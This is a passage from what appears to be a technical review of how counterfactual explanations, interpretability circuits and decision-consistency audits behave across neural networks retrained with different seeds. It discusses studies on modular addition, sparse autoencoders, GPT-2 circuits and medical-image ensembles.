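In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) trained several linear heads on each of 23 combinations of dataset and encoder, varying only the initial weights. For each head, they searched for counterfactuals by moving an embedding in steps that raised the score of the second most likely class. A search succeeded if the decision changed within a fixed distance and number of steps.

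Accuracy varied by at most 3 percentage points between heads in 22 of the 23 combinations, but the success rate usually varied much more. For film reviews encoded with the language model BERT, all heads had the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point, while success rates differed by up to 33 points. The largest range in success rates was 59 points, for a combination of film posters and plot summaries in which accuracy varied by 2 points. The smallest was 6 points, for one encoder on chest X-rays.

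Gemou and colleagues conclude that counterfactual explanations are brittle as tools for auditing models. But they ran a new search on every head and did not test one head's counterfactuals on another, so their experiment does not measure transfer. Success rates can also differ between heads that have the same boundary. Doubling all the weights and biases of a linear head leaves its boundary in place but doubles the length of each step, so a search that would have run out of steps may reach the boundary.

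Part of the variation probably comes from the boundaries. When Gemou and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights, heads whose boundaries lay further from the data had lower success rates. Their estimate of this distance does not depend on the scale of the weights. Running each head's counterfactual embeddings through all the other heads would settle how much transfers, and would take very little computation.

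### Moving towards typical cases

Models trained on the same data tend to disagree where the data are sparse. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, therefore steer counterfactuals towards regions where members of the desired class are common. Their method, DensityFlow, trains a classifier with one extra class for random noise. The desired class's score minus the noise class's score estimates how dense the desired class is around an input. A second network learns to move inputs to the desired class, with penalties for long paths and for ending in a sparse region.

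Tan and colleagues tested the counterfactuals on seven models, including a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and two neural networks. The table gives the average percentage of counterfactuals that these models put in the desired class:

| Dataset | Best of four earlier methods | DensityFlow | Without the density term | Without alignment to the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 75.2 | 90.1 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
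| Compas | 61.0 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 69.8 |
| HELOC | 76.5 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| Blood | 50.9 | 66.2 | 49.5 | 53.1 |

Density helped on all four datasets, by 4 to 17 percentage points. But DensityFlow also adjusts its classifier to the decisions of the seven models later used to test its counterfactuals. The last column gives results without this step, which better indicate how DensityFlow would perform on models it has not queried. In that column, its advantage over earlier methods is small on two datasets and absent on HELOC. None of these figures estimates performance on retrained networks, because the seven models are of different types and should disagree more than copies of one network trained with different seeds.

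The lender's networks show why density can help counterfactuals transfer. Deposits equal salary in every file, so a typical approved applicant has at least 2,000 of each. For the applicant with 1,800 of each, DensityFlow's counterfactual should therefore raise both to at least 2,000, and A, B and every mixture of the two would then approve her. The counterfactual transfers because it also raises her salary, which makes no difference if the lender uses A.

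Typical cases are also a poor guide for unusual applicants. Tan and colleagues warn that some meaningful cases are rare and that historical data may contain few members of some groups. Advice based on that data does not help an applicant who could easily take in a lodger but cannot raise her salary.

### When a counterfactual is true of only one network

Some researchers use a second network to judge whether a counterfactual is faithful to the first. Tiny, meaningless changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, can flip a network's decision, but they often depend on details of that network's weights. A flip that also occurs in another network therefore seems more likely to come from a meaningful change.

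Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, train a second classifier to imitate the one they are explaining, starting from separate initial weights. Their non-adversarial rate is

NA = (counterfactuals that flip both classifiers) / (counterfactuals that flip the explained one),

and they use it as a measure of fidelity. A counterfactual that flips only the explained classifier lowers the score.

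Yet that counterfactual is true of the explained classifier, whose decision does change. Following the advice "Raise your deposits to 2,100" would change A's decision but not B's. If the lender trained a second network to imitate A on the existing files, the result could be B, because A and B make the same decisions on those files. The test would then count a correct explanation of A as unfaithful. The failure may reveal a quirk of A, but that quirk is part of how A makes decisions.

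A counterfactual can also transfer without giving people useful information. Bender and colleagues point out that a pattern of noise that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass their test. They found a milder case with a classifier that detects blond hair in celebrity photographs. The method SCE had a non-adversarial rate of 96.5 percent, against 82.7 percent for their own method, DiDAE, but SCE often reached this rate by adding masks and textures that did not look like part of a face.

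They therefore give more weight to whether counterfactuals help correct a classifier that relies on the wrong features. Retraining with DiDAE's counterfactuals removed 35.5 percent of the classifier's average error across groups of photographs, compared with 23.4 percent for SCE in a single run. A third method, DAE, had a non-adversarial rate of 95.4 percent but removed only 5 percent of the error, so a high rate of transfer was a poor sign of a useful explanation on these photographs.

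Testing a counterfactual on a retrained network makes more sense as a check on the broader lesson that people draw from it. If a photograph with darker hair gets a different decision, a reader will conclude that the classifier responds to hair colour. This conclusion can be wrong, for example if faint noise elsewhere in the edited image caused the change. Failure on a second network is a reason to suspect this, but tests on the explained network can provide better evidence. A researcher can make small changes to the counterfactual, or apply the same edit to other photographs, and see whether the decision still flips. If it does, the explained network responds consistently to the edit, whether or not other networks do.

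Which property matters more depends on how the explanation will be used. An applicant who will reapply next year needs a counterfactual that transfers, because a different network may decide her case. An auditor of the network now in use also needs to know about behavior that retrained copies don't share. Suppose the network approves anyone with exactly seven bank cards, but no retrained copy does this. Methods that look for stable counterfactuals would tend to avoid these approvals, so an auditor who relied on such methods could miss the network's most important fault.

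## Comparisons of the internal mechanisms of networks that behave alike

Attributions and counterfactuals relate a network's decisions to its inputs but don't describe the computation in between. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain that computation, usually by finding circuits, which are small groups of internal units that together carry out one step. The universality hypothesis holds that similar networks trained on similar tasks form similar circuits. If it is true, retrained networks make similar decisions because they use similar circuits, and an explanation of one network's circuits should transfer to the others.

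### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 numbers. The task has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so one can test them all. Two networks that answer all of them correctly make the same decision on every input.

In the networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed most closely, the numbers lie evenly spaced around a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 360°/59. They describe two algorithms that start from this circle:

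- The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b. The score for answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
- The Pizza averages the two points and finds which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. Its score is the Clock's score multiplied by the absolute value of cos(w(a − b)/2).

On a 12-hour clock, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both equal 1, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. But the midpoint of 0 and 1 is 0.97 of the way to the rim, while that of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 of the way. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre, so the Pizza cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w.

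Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer that had ordinary attention (the part that sets how much each input position contributes) with one whose attention was constant, so that both numbers always counted equally. Three tests separated them:

| Test | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy after removing all but three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

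Gradient symmetricity measures how similar a score's gradients are with respect to the two input numbers. It is high for the Pizza, in which only the sum of the two points matters. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the correct answer's score depends only on a − b, as it does in the Pizza. The third test is an intervention that leaves the network with a single circle. After this intervention, the constant-attention network was right on 32.8 percent of inputs, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts.

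Two networks can agree on every possible input and still respond differently to changes in their internals. These two networks differed in the strength of their attention, though, not in their seed. When Zhong and colleagues varied that strength, strong attention led to the Clock and weak attention to the Pizza. The transition was fairly sharp and also depended on the network's width. The two algorithms cover only a minority of the networks, since just 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves.

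### The same algorithm with different parts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, did vary the seed. Their tasks generalize modular addition. In one, the network receives two ways of rearranging five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. They propose that networks solve such tasks in three steps:

1. Turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
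2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined operation ab.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal. This sum is highest when c = ab.

A rule ρ that assigns matrices in this way is called a representation, and each task has several. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and choosing a representation means choosing w.

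Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this algorithm in networks of two architectures on seven tasks, with four seeds each. In the network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance of the scores, and removing the rest did not increase the loss. But the 50 networks they trained on rearrangements, using different seeds, differed in which representations they used and how many. Two of the six representations were common, three were less common, and one never appeared.

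This is called weak universality, meaning that the networks share general principles. Under strong universality, they would share the particular circuits. The explanation that a network adds using circles would then transfer to a retrained network, but an explanation that specifies which circles it uses might not. Removing a particular circle could ruin one network but not affect another that never used it.

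Even the shared algorithm is now in doubt. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets, which are subsets of operations grouped much as numbers are grouped by remainder. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) consider that this finding refutes the claim that networks generally use the matrix algorithm.

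### The dispute over the Clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that trained networks do not use the Clock at all. They start from the finding that a unit in the first layer after attention receives an input close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are fixed for each unit. If φ = φ′ in every unit, the inputs to the layer form a disc made up of the Pizza's midpoints. They found this disc in both a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

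They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most strongly. The distributions for networks with ordinary and constant attention were only 0.03 apart on a standard measure of distance. Both were between 0.17 and 0.20 away from the distribution for networks that receive a and b through separate inputs.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the Clock cannot occur, but the proof assumes that units have the additive form above, which contains no product of a and b. The case against the Clock therefore depends on the measurements, which are less uniform than the conclusion suggests. For gradient symmetricity, the distance between ordinary and constant attention was 0.775. They call this small in the text but a very strong difference in the accompanying table. A few units in the ordinary-attention networks also had a term that depends directly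 on a + b, as in the Clock.

These results fit a continuum better than two separate algorithms. The networks with ordinary attention were spread widely along it, although they differed only in their random initialization. For retrained networks, this spread matters more than the original contrast because it means that initialization alone can change how much a network's scores depend on a − b.

The older view still appears in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of very small networks over many seeds, which describes the split between Clock and Pizza as documented. The study also found that changing the hardware, or the order in which the computer adds numbers, can determine whether a network with a given seed learns to generalize. Repeating a training run with the same seed may therefore not reproduce the same network.

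McCracken and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to numbers close together on that circle, and several circles together single it out.

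A description can always fit more networks if it leaves out detail. "It computes a + b" fits every accurate network but does not explain how any of them computes the sum. The description by McCracken and colleagues is more informative. It predicts that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock, which their experiments confirmed, but it does not predict the effect of removing a particular circle.

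### Different mechanisms or different descriptions

Two explanations describe different mechanisms if they predict different results for some intervention on the network, and the same mechanism otherwise. Raising only an applicant's deposits is enough to show that the lender's networks A and B have different mechanisms. If two networks agree on every possible input, showing a difference in mechanism requires intervening on or measuring something inside them.

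He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, construct an extreme case with two small random systems. The units feed back into one another in the first system and form a simple chain in the second, but in both, the output depends on the input two steps earlier with exactly the same probabilities. Setting the input and reading the output two steps later therefore cannot distinguish the systems, however many times one does it. Recording a single unit in between gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

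The internal mechanisms of two trained networks are hard to compare because their parts have no common labels. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so "unit 12 detects edges" can fail to transfer even to an exact copy with its units in another order. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) extends this point to directions in a network's activations, the values its units take for a given input. It proposes, based on a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m, that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. If so, researchers would have to rotate the directions in an explanation before testing it on another network. A good match after rotation can be weak evidence, because any set of perpendicular directions of equal length can be rotated exactly onto any other such set of the same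 size. Researchers therefore have to test the rotation on features that were not used to find it.

Another way around the problem is to compare which inputs each network represents as similar, since this does not depend on how its units are labelled or rotated. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) find the 50 training images that each model represents as most similar to a given image, and count how many of these two models share. Their models differ in architecture and training, so the results are not evidence about networks that differ only in their random seed. But the overlap varied from image to image, and a small network could predict it from one model's representation, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77. Nobody has shown that this also holds for retrained networks, but if it does, a developer could estimate the inputs for which their internal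 representations are likely to match.

Even a single network can have several explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

- Several circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour. This happens, for example, if two units carry the same signal and either is enough.
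- One circuit could have several interpretations. A unit that computes OR when a high value means "true" computes AND when a high value means "false".
- Several algorithms could match the network's internal states under intervention.
- One algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

Two researchers could therefore study the same network, publish different circuits, and both be right by their own criteria. If they studied two retrained networks instead, they might wrongly conclude that the networks work differently. They might also wrongly conclude that the networks work the same way, because an algorithm that fits both may be only one of several that fit each.

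Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. One could require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or let people control it. But an explanation can meet this standard for one network and fail for the next, so transfer still needs a separate test. The remaining ambiguity depends on how strict the criteria for an explanation are, and exhaustive checks on tiny networks cannot show how much remains in large ones.

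### Features that depend on the explaining tool

Much of the work on mechanisms in language models uses sparse autoencoders. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of activations, and a single activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "legal language".

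In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations with different seeds. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30 percent of their features across seeds. Features also overlapped only partly in other layers, in two other language models and with several autoencoder designs. A popular design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features depended more on the seed than an older design did.

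This experiment varied the autoencoder while keeping the language model the same. As with sampling noise in SHAP, the explaining tool can produce differences by itself, so an overlap of 30 percent between autoencoders trained on two retrained language models would not be evidence that the models differ.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to break down the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, add that the features that do not reappear across seeds matter less than their number suggests. The features that did reappear carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

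The unstable features also reflected structure that did reappear. Suppose a concept occupies a plane within the activations. One autoencoder may describe the plane with directions at 0° and 90°, and another with directions at 45° and 135°, so they share no directions even though they describe the same plane. Part of the low overlap therefore comes from autoencoders describing the same structure differently, and comparing planes or larger subspaces could reveal agreement that comparing single features misses.

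### Circuits in networks trained from different seeds

He and colleagues varied the seed of the network being explained itself. They began with 30 small recurrent networks that process a sequence of zeros and ones and output, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 were always correct. To find the units that store this information, He and colleagues replaced the values of some units with values from a different sequence and checked whether the network continued as if it had processed that sequence. The smallest set of units that worked more than 90 percent of the time contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

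They then applied the same method to five versions of GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads (separate attention units). The five versions shared one training recipe and differed only in the seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each set of heads, the test had three steps:

1. Give the model the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so that the right answer is John, and record the outputs of the chosen heads at the last word.
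2. Give it the original sentence, but replace the outputs of those heads with the recorded ones.
3. Count a success if the model now prefers John to Mary.

All the models were at least 98.9 percent accurate on the task. Each of the five retrained copies needed two heads to reach the required success rate of 90 percent, and in each copy only one of the 10,296 possible pairs was sufficient. The circuit was therefore unique by this criterion, unlike those in the tiny networks of Méloux and colleagues. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads, but it is not a retrained copy, because its training differed in more than the seed.

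With a required success rate of 95 percent, some of the five models needed two heads and others three. The difference in mechanism behind this may be small. If the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1 percent of the time in one model and 94.9 percent in another, the circuit sizes are two and three although the models are almost the same. In one of the five, the size changed from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy remained above 97 percent. Comparing success rates would show more than comparing sizes. At this threshold, the claim that at most three heads are enough transfers among all five models, but the claim that exactly two are needed does not.

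Sampling error can create further differences. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 prompts per set of heads, in 38 percent of cases the best set appeared to pass a threshold that it actually missed by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, this still happened in 16 percent of cases. The error arises because some sets look better than they are by luck, and picking the best of many sets favors those.

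The number of heads also does not determine where they are. Within a layer, the numbering of heads is arbitrary, so a change from head 3 to head 8 may mean nothing. A change of layer is more likely to matter, because later layers work on the results of earlier ones. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability research should study training, cites Rivière and Trott's (2025) finding that the heads most important for telling word senses apart are in different layers in different seeds. It also notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether the same circuit exists in a copy trained from another seed.

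## Audits that compare the decisions of retrained networks

Finding a circuit in one network takes a lot of work, and looking for it in every retrained copy takes more. It is much cheaper to compare the networks' decisions. A decision-consistency audit across retrained networks has five steps:

1. Train several networks that differ only in chance factors such as the seed.
2. Keep those whose accuracy is close to the best.
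3. Run them on the same inputs.
4. Score each input by how well the networks agree on it.
5. Flag the inputs with low scores and refer them to a person.

A lender could retrain its network with different random seeds and compare the decisions to find the applicants whose outcomes depend on the seed. The average agreement between the networks means little by itself, since accurate networks often agree even if their errors are independent.

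### Which networks count as equally good

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, compared the decisions of retrained networks on five sets of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They trained 50 networks for each of the 20 combinations of image set and architecture. The networks in each combination started from the same pretrained weights, except for a new last layer whose initial weights depended on the seed.

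For step 2, the researchers calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for each network's error rate. A network counted as equally good if its interval overlapped that of the best network in its group, and only two of the 1,000 networks failed this test. But the intervals are wide when there are few test images. The breast ultrasound test set has only 156, so ResNet-50s with error rates of up to about 21 percent counted as equally good, although the best one had an error rate of 9.6 percent.

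Lockfisch and colleagues also tried McNemar's test, which compares two networks using only the images that exactly one of them gets right. For one architecture on the CT scans, 12 percent of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best by this test. This comparison is too strict because the network that scores best out of 50 on a test set does so partly by luck. When they used the first network they had trained as the reference instead, 67 percent were indistinguishable from it. A developer who wants to learn whether a decision would stay the same after retraining can keep in the comparison every network they would have been willing to deploy.

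### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues define two measures of how much a set S of equally good models disagrees with the model in use, h₀, on n inputs:

- Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one model in S disagrees with h₀, or (1/n) Σᵢ max 1{h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)}.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single model in S disagrees with h₀, or max (1/n) Σᵢ 1{h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)}.

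Each maximum is over the models h in S. Suppose a lender has a network in use and two retrained copies:

| Applicant | Right decision | Network in use | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | approve | reject | approve |
| 2 | approve | reject | approve | approve |
| 3 | reject | reject | reject | approve |
| 4 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5 | approve | approve | approve | approve |

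All three networks are equally accurate, with one mistake each. If the lender switched to either copy, two of the five applicants would get a different decision, so the discrepancy is 40 percent. Applicants 1, 2 and 3 would each get a different decision from at least one copy, so the ambiguity is 60 percent.

The error rate limits discrepancy but not ambiguity. In the 100-point example by Marx and colleagues, discrepancy is 50 percent but ambiguity is 100 percent. In COMPAS, a real dataset about whether defendants reoffend, they found that a linear classifier only 1 percent less accurate than the best one changed over 17 percent of the predictions (discrepancy), and that the choice of classifier affected the predictions for 44 percent of the people (ambiguity).

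These figures are exact worst cases. Marx and colleagues find the discrepancy by using integer programming to search all linear classifiers within the tolerance for the one that disagrees with h₀ most often. They find the ambiguity by looking, for each person, for the most accurate classifier that gives that person a different prediction. Nobody can search all the weights of a large neural network this way, so audits of networks rely on a sample of training runs. The sample gives lower figures, partly because it is small and partly because training may never produce the worst case. Someone studying the effects of retraining can ignore a worst case that training never produces.

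Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun extend ambiguity and discrepancy to predicted risks in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022). They also calculate a viable prediction range, the range of risks that equally good models assign to the same person. In their experiments, a dataset on arrests had the highest discrepancy while one on sleep apnoea had the highest ambiguity, so an audit should report both. The results also changed when they chose the competing models by a different measure of performance.

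### Diagnoses that depend on the seed

Lockfisch and colleagues call an image unstable if the 50 networks do not all agree on it. The share of unstable test images ranged from 1.2 percent (blood cells with the ConvNeXt architecture) to 50 percent (breast ultrasounds with EfficientNetB2). Two of these EfficientNetB2 networks, picked at random, disagreed on about 11 percent of the ultrasounds, so the 50 percent figure does not mean that retraining changes half of the diagnoses. Like ambiguity, the share of unstable images can only grow as the audit includes more networks, while the average disagreement between pairs does not tend to grow.

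They also score each image separately. If n_c of the M networks choose class c, the share of pairs that agree is

Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (M(M − 1)), summed over the classes.

The share of network pairs that agree is rescaled to equal 1 when all the networks agree and 0 when they split as evenly as possible. When 50 networks split 45 to 5 between two classes, 82 percent of the pairs agree and the rescaled score is 0.64.

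Step 5 tested ensembles of two, five and ten networks that decide only when all members agree. Two ensembles of ten will almost never contradict each other. Even if retrained networks are equally likely to give either of two diagnoses, the chance that one ensemble is unanimous for the first and the other for the second is about 2 in a million. Yet for two of the architectures, the reported stability on breast ultrasounds was lower for ensembles of ten than for single networks. For ResNet-50, it fell from 90.0 to 87.9 percent. The measure counts an image as stable only if both ensembles decide it, so the fall must come almost entirely from images that only one ensemble decided.

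Agreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the networks share. On the retinal scans, the average error rate was between 9 and 14 percent, depending on the architecture, but pairs of networks disagreed on only 4 to 6 percent of them. When one network makes a mistake, the other either disagrees or makes the same mistake, so two networks must have given the same wrong diagnosis for at least 4.5 to 8 percent of the scans. Lockfisch and colleagues also found consistently wrong diagnoses on the chest X-rays, and warn against treating an ensemble's agreement as correctness.

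The researchers also compared a small and a large version of EfficientNet in another 500 training runs. On the ultrasounds and retinal scans, the large version was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and its share of stable images was 13 points higher for the ultrasounds and 10 points higher for the retinal scans. On the other three datasets, accuracy and overall stability barely changed. But about 5 percent of the CT scans and X-rays were stable with one version and unstable with the other, so an audit of one architecture does not show which patients' images would be unstable with another.

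### A score that includes nearby inputs

Counting votes ignores how close each network was to deciding otherwise. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate propose a score for two-class problems that uses the networks' outputs instead:

c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − (1/(M·S)) Σₖ Σⱼ |fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ)|.

Here fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to one fixed class, and f̄(x) is the average over M networks. The points v₁ to v_S are random points at a small distance σ from x. For language models, they are altered embeddings, because one cannot change a sentence by a tiny amount. The score is the ensemble's margin minus the average change in its members' outputs when the input changes slightly.

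Suppose three networks give an applicant approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8, which is a margin of 0.3 above the approval threshold of 0.5. If small changes to the application move the outputs by 0.05 on average, subtracting this from the margin gives a score of 0.25. If they move the outputs by 0.28, the score is 0.02. All three networks approve the applicant in both cases, but an audit that flags scores below 0.1 would refer her to a person in the second case. A drop of 0.28 would lower the third network's output from 0.7 to 0.42 and change its decision.

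The formula does not include disagreement between the members. Outputs of 1, 1 and 0.4 also average 0.8 and so have the same margin, although one of the networks rejects the applicant. A high score still limits disagreement, because the average cannot be far above one half if many outputs are below one half. If the score is c, at most a fraction 1 − 2c of the networks can disagree with the ensemble, which is 20 percent for a score of 0.4.

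### The guarantee and its assumptions

An auditor can train only a few networks but wants to know about all the equally good networks that training could produce. Banerjee and colleagues prove a theorem that relates the two. It assumes that

- the M networks are independent draws from the Rashomon set,
- the score at x, calculated over the whole set, is at least β,
- every network in the set has an output at x within ε₂ of the set's average, and
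- between x and the nearby points, no network's output changes by more than η per unit of distance.

Then, for any shortfall ε₁,

Pr(c(x) ≥ β − ε₁) ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−Mε₁²/(8ε₂²)) − 2·exp(−Sε₁²/(8η²σ²)) − 2·exp(−Mε₁²/(8η²σ²)).

If an input has a high score over the whole set, a small ensemble will probably give it a high score too, and this becomes more likely as the number of networks and nearby points grows. The theorem does not show whether inputs that fail its assumptions are consistent.

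An auditor needs the reverse inference, from the small ensemble's score to the whole set's. The theorem does not state this, but its proof limits the gap between the two scores in both directions, so the inference holds under the same conditions on the networks. However, an auditor cannot check from a few networks that every possible network has an output within ε₂ of the average. If that were known, and β were larger than ε₂, the audit would be unnecessary, because the average would be further from one half than any network's output is from the average, and all the networks would make the same decision.

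The bound is also weak for realistic ensembles. Banerjee and colleagues allow a shortfall of 0.01 in their experiments. With 30 networks, the lower bound on the probability is then below zero, and so guarantees nothing, unless every output lies within about 0.023 of the average. They acknowledge that the bound is conservative, and the support for the score comes from the experiments.

### Audit risk and audit cost

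Audit risk is the share of inputs on which the decision is wrong but the audit does not flag it. Audit cost is the share on which the decision is right but the audit flags it, which wastes a reviewer's time. Both definitions assume that the reviewer always finds the right answer. Raising the score threshold reduces audit risk but increases audit cost.

Banerjee and colleagues measured both on five tasks. They fine-tuned the language models BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, and BERT to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They gave a third language model, T0, table rows written out as text, and it predicted whether a bank's client would open a fixed-term savings account and classified people in the Adult Income dataset. For each task, they kept 100 networks whose error rate was within 3 percentage points of the best, then drew 500 random ensembles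 of each size from them. They aimed to choose the highest threshold at which the share of flagged inputs was at most 15 points above the ensemble's error rate, but the shares in their results exceed this limit by 2 to 9 points.

The table gives risk and cost as percentages of all test inputs, added up from their detailed results:

| Task | Risk, 1 network | Risk, 10 | Risk, all 100 | Cost, 1 network | Cost, 10 | Cost, all 100 |
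|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 6.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 12.4 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 18.2 |
| Bank clients, T0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 22.7 |
| Adult Income, T0 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 23.0 |

Larger ensembles missed fewer mistakes on every task, and the first few extra networks helped most. For BERT on sentence pairs, three networks reduced the risk from 6.8 to 3.6 percent. But each time the risk fell, the ensembles also flagged more correct decisions. Ten BERT networks missed about 4 percentage points fewer mistakes than one, but flagged 7 points more correct decisions. A single network with a stricter threshold might have done as well. The experiments do not rule this out, because they compare ensembles at nearly the same threshold rather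 than at the same number of flags.

Banerjee and colleagues also conclude that modest ensembles closely reproduce the audit decisions of all 100 networks. For BERT on sentence pairs, the audit outcome matched that of the full set for 73 percent of inputs with one network, 89 percent with ten and 91 percent with 30. Some of this convergence is automatic, because the small ensembles are drawn from the same 100 networks they are compared with. Comparing them with 100 newly trained networks would be a stricter test.

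Even with all 100 networks, the audit missed 12 percent of BERT's mistakes on sentence pairs and 29 percent of T0's mistakes on bank clients. On those inputs, the ensemble was wrong by a large margin and small changes made little difference, so it received a high score.

### Scores from a single network

Training many networks takes a lot of compute, and *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024), by Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, proposes a score that needs only one. The score takes the network's confidence at random points around the input's embedding and subtracts the average change in its output. The paper gives a probabilistic guarantee that inputs with a high enough score keep the same prediction across a broad class of fine-tuned models. In the paper's experiments, the score predicted disagreement between such models better than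 competing measures.

Banerjee and colleagues got a much less favourable result. They calculated the absolute rank correlation between each score and the disagreement between pairs of networks, using all 100 networks. When they computed the scores from one network, the correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.79 for their own score, but from 0.01 to 0.68 for the earlier one.

Most of this difference probably comes from the version they tested. It always uses the probability of the same class, so an applicant whom every network confidently rejects, with a 0.02 probability of approval, gets a score of about 0.02 and looks inconsistent. As they note, the original score uses the probability of the predicted class, which is 0.98 here. That form almost always equals one half plus a variant of their own score in which the margin is an average over the nearby points. They also tested this variant, and with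 one network its correlations were 0.67 to 0.80, about the same as those of their main score.

Using more networks made a clearer difference. For BERT on sentence pairs, the correlation for the main score rose from 0.79 with one network to 0.89 with five. The penalty for local changes added little. With ten networks, the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.89 across the tasks with or without the penalty, so an auditor who already has ten networks could rank inputs almost as well by the ensemble's margin alone.

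### What a pass supports

All these audits test decisions, not explanations. If an input passes an audit that included enough networks, that is evidence that another network trained in the same way would make the same decision on it. If most of a representative sample passes, such a network should also agree with the audited ones on most other inputs from the same source. A pass is not evidence that the networks rely on the same features or that their boundaries lie in the same direction from the input.

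The scores depend little on the reasons for a decision, as the lender's networks A and B show. A bases its decisions on deposits and B on salary. Suppose one ensemble has 20 copies of A, another has ten copies of A and ten of B, and every network turns its scores into probabilities in the same way. Both ensembles are unanimous on every file, so ambiguity and discrepancy are zero. Small random changes to a file affect A's output as much as B's on average, since A responds to deposits exactly as B responds to salary. The formula of Banerjee and colleagues averages the size of the changes in output but ignores which feature caused them, so with enough nearby points it gives the two ensembles the same score for every applicant.

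We learn more about explanations from a failed audit. If half of the retrained networks approve an applicant whom the network in use rejects, an explanation of the rejection cannot transfer to that half, because they did not reject the applicant. For applicants who pass the audit, the lender can test a counterfactual on the networks it has already trained. In the mixed ensemble, advice to raise only deposits would fail on the ten copies of B.

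## Audits that compare a model's explanations with its decisions

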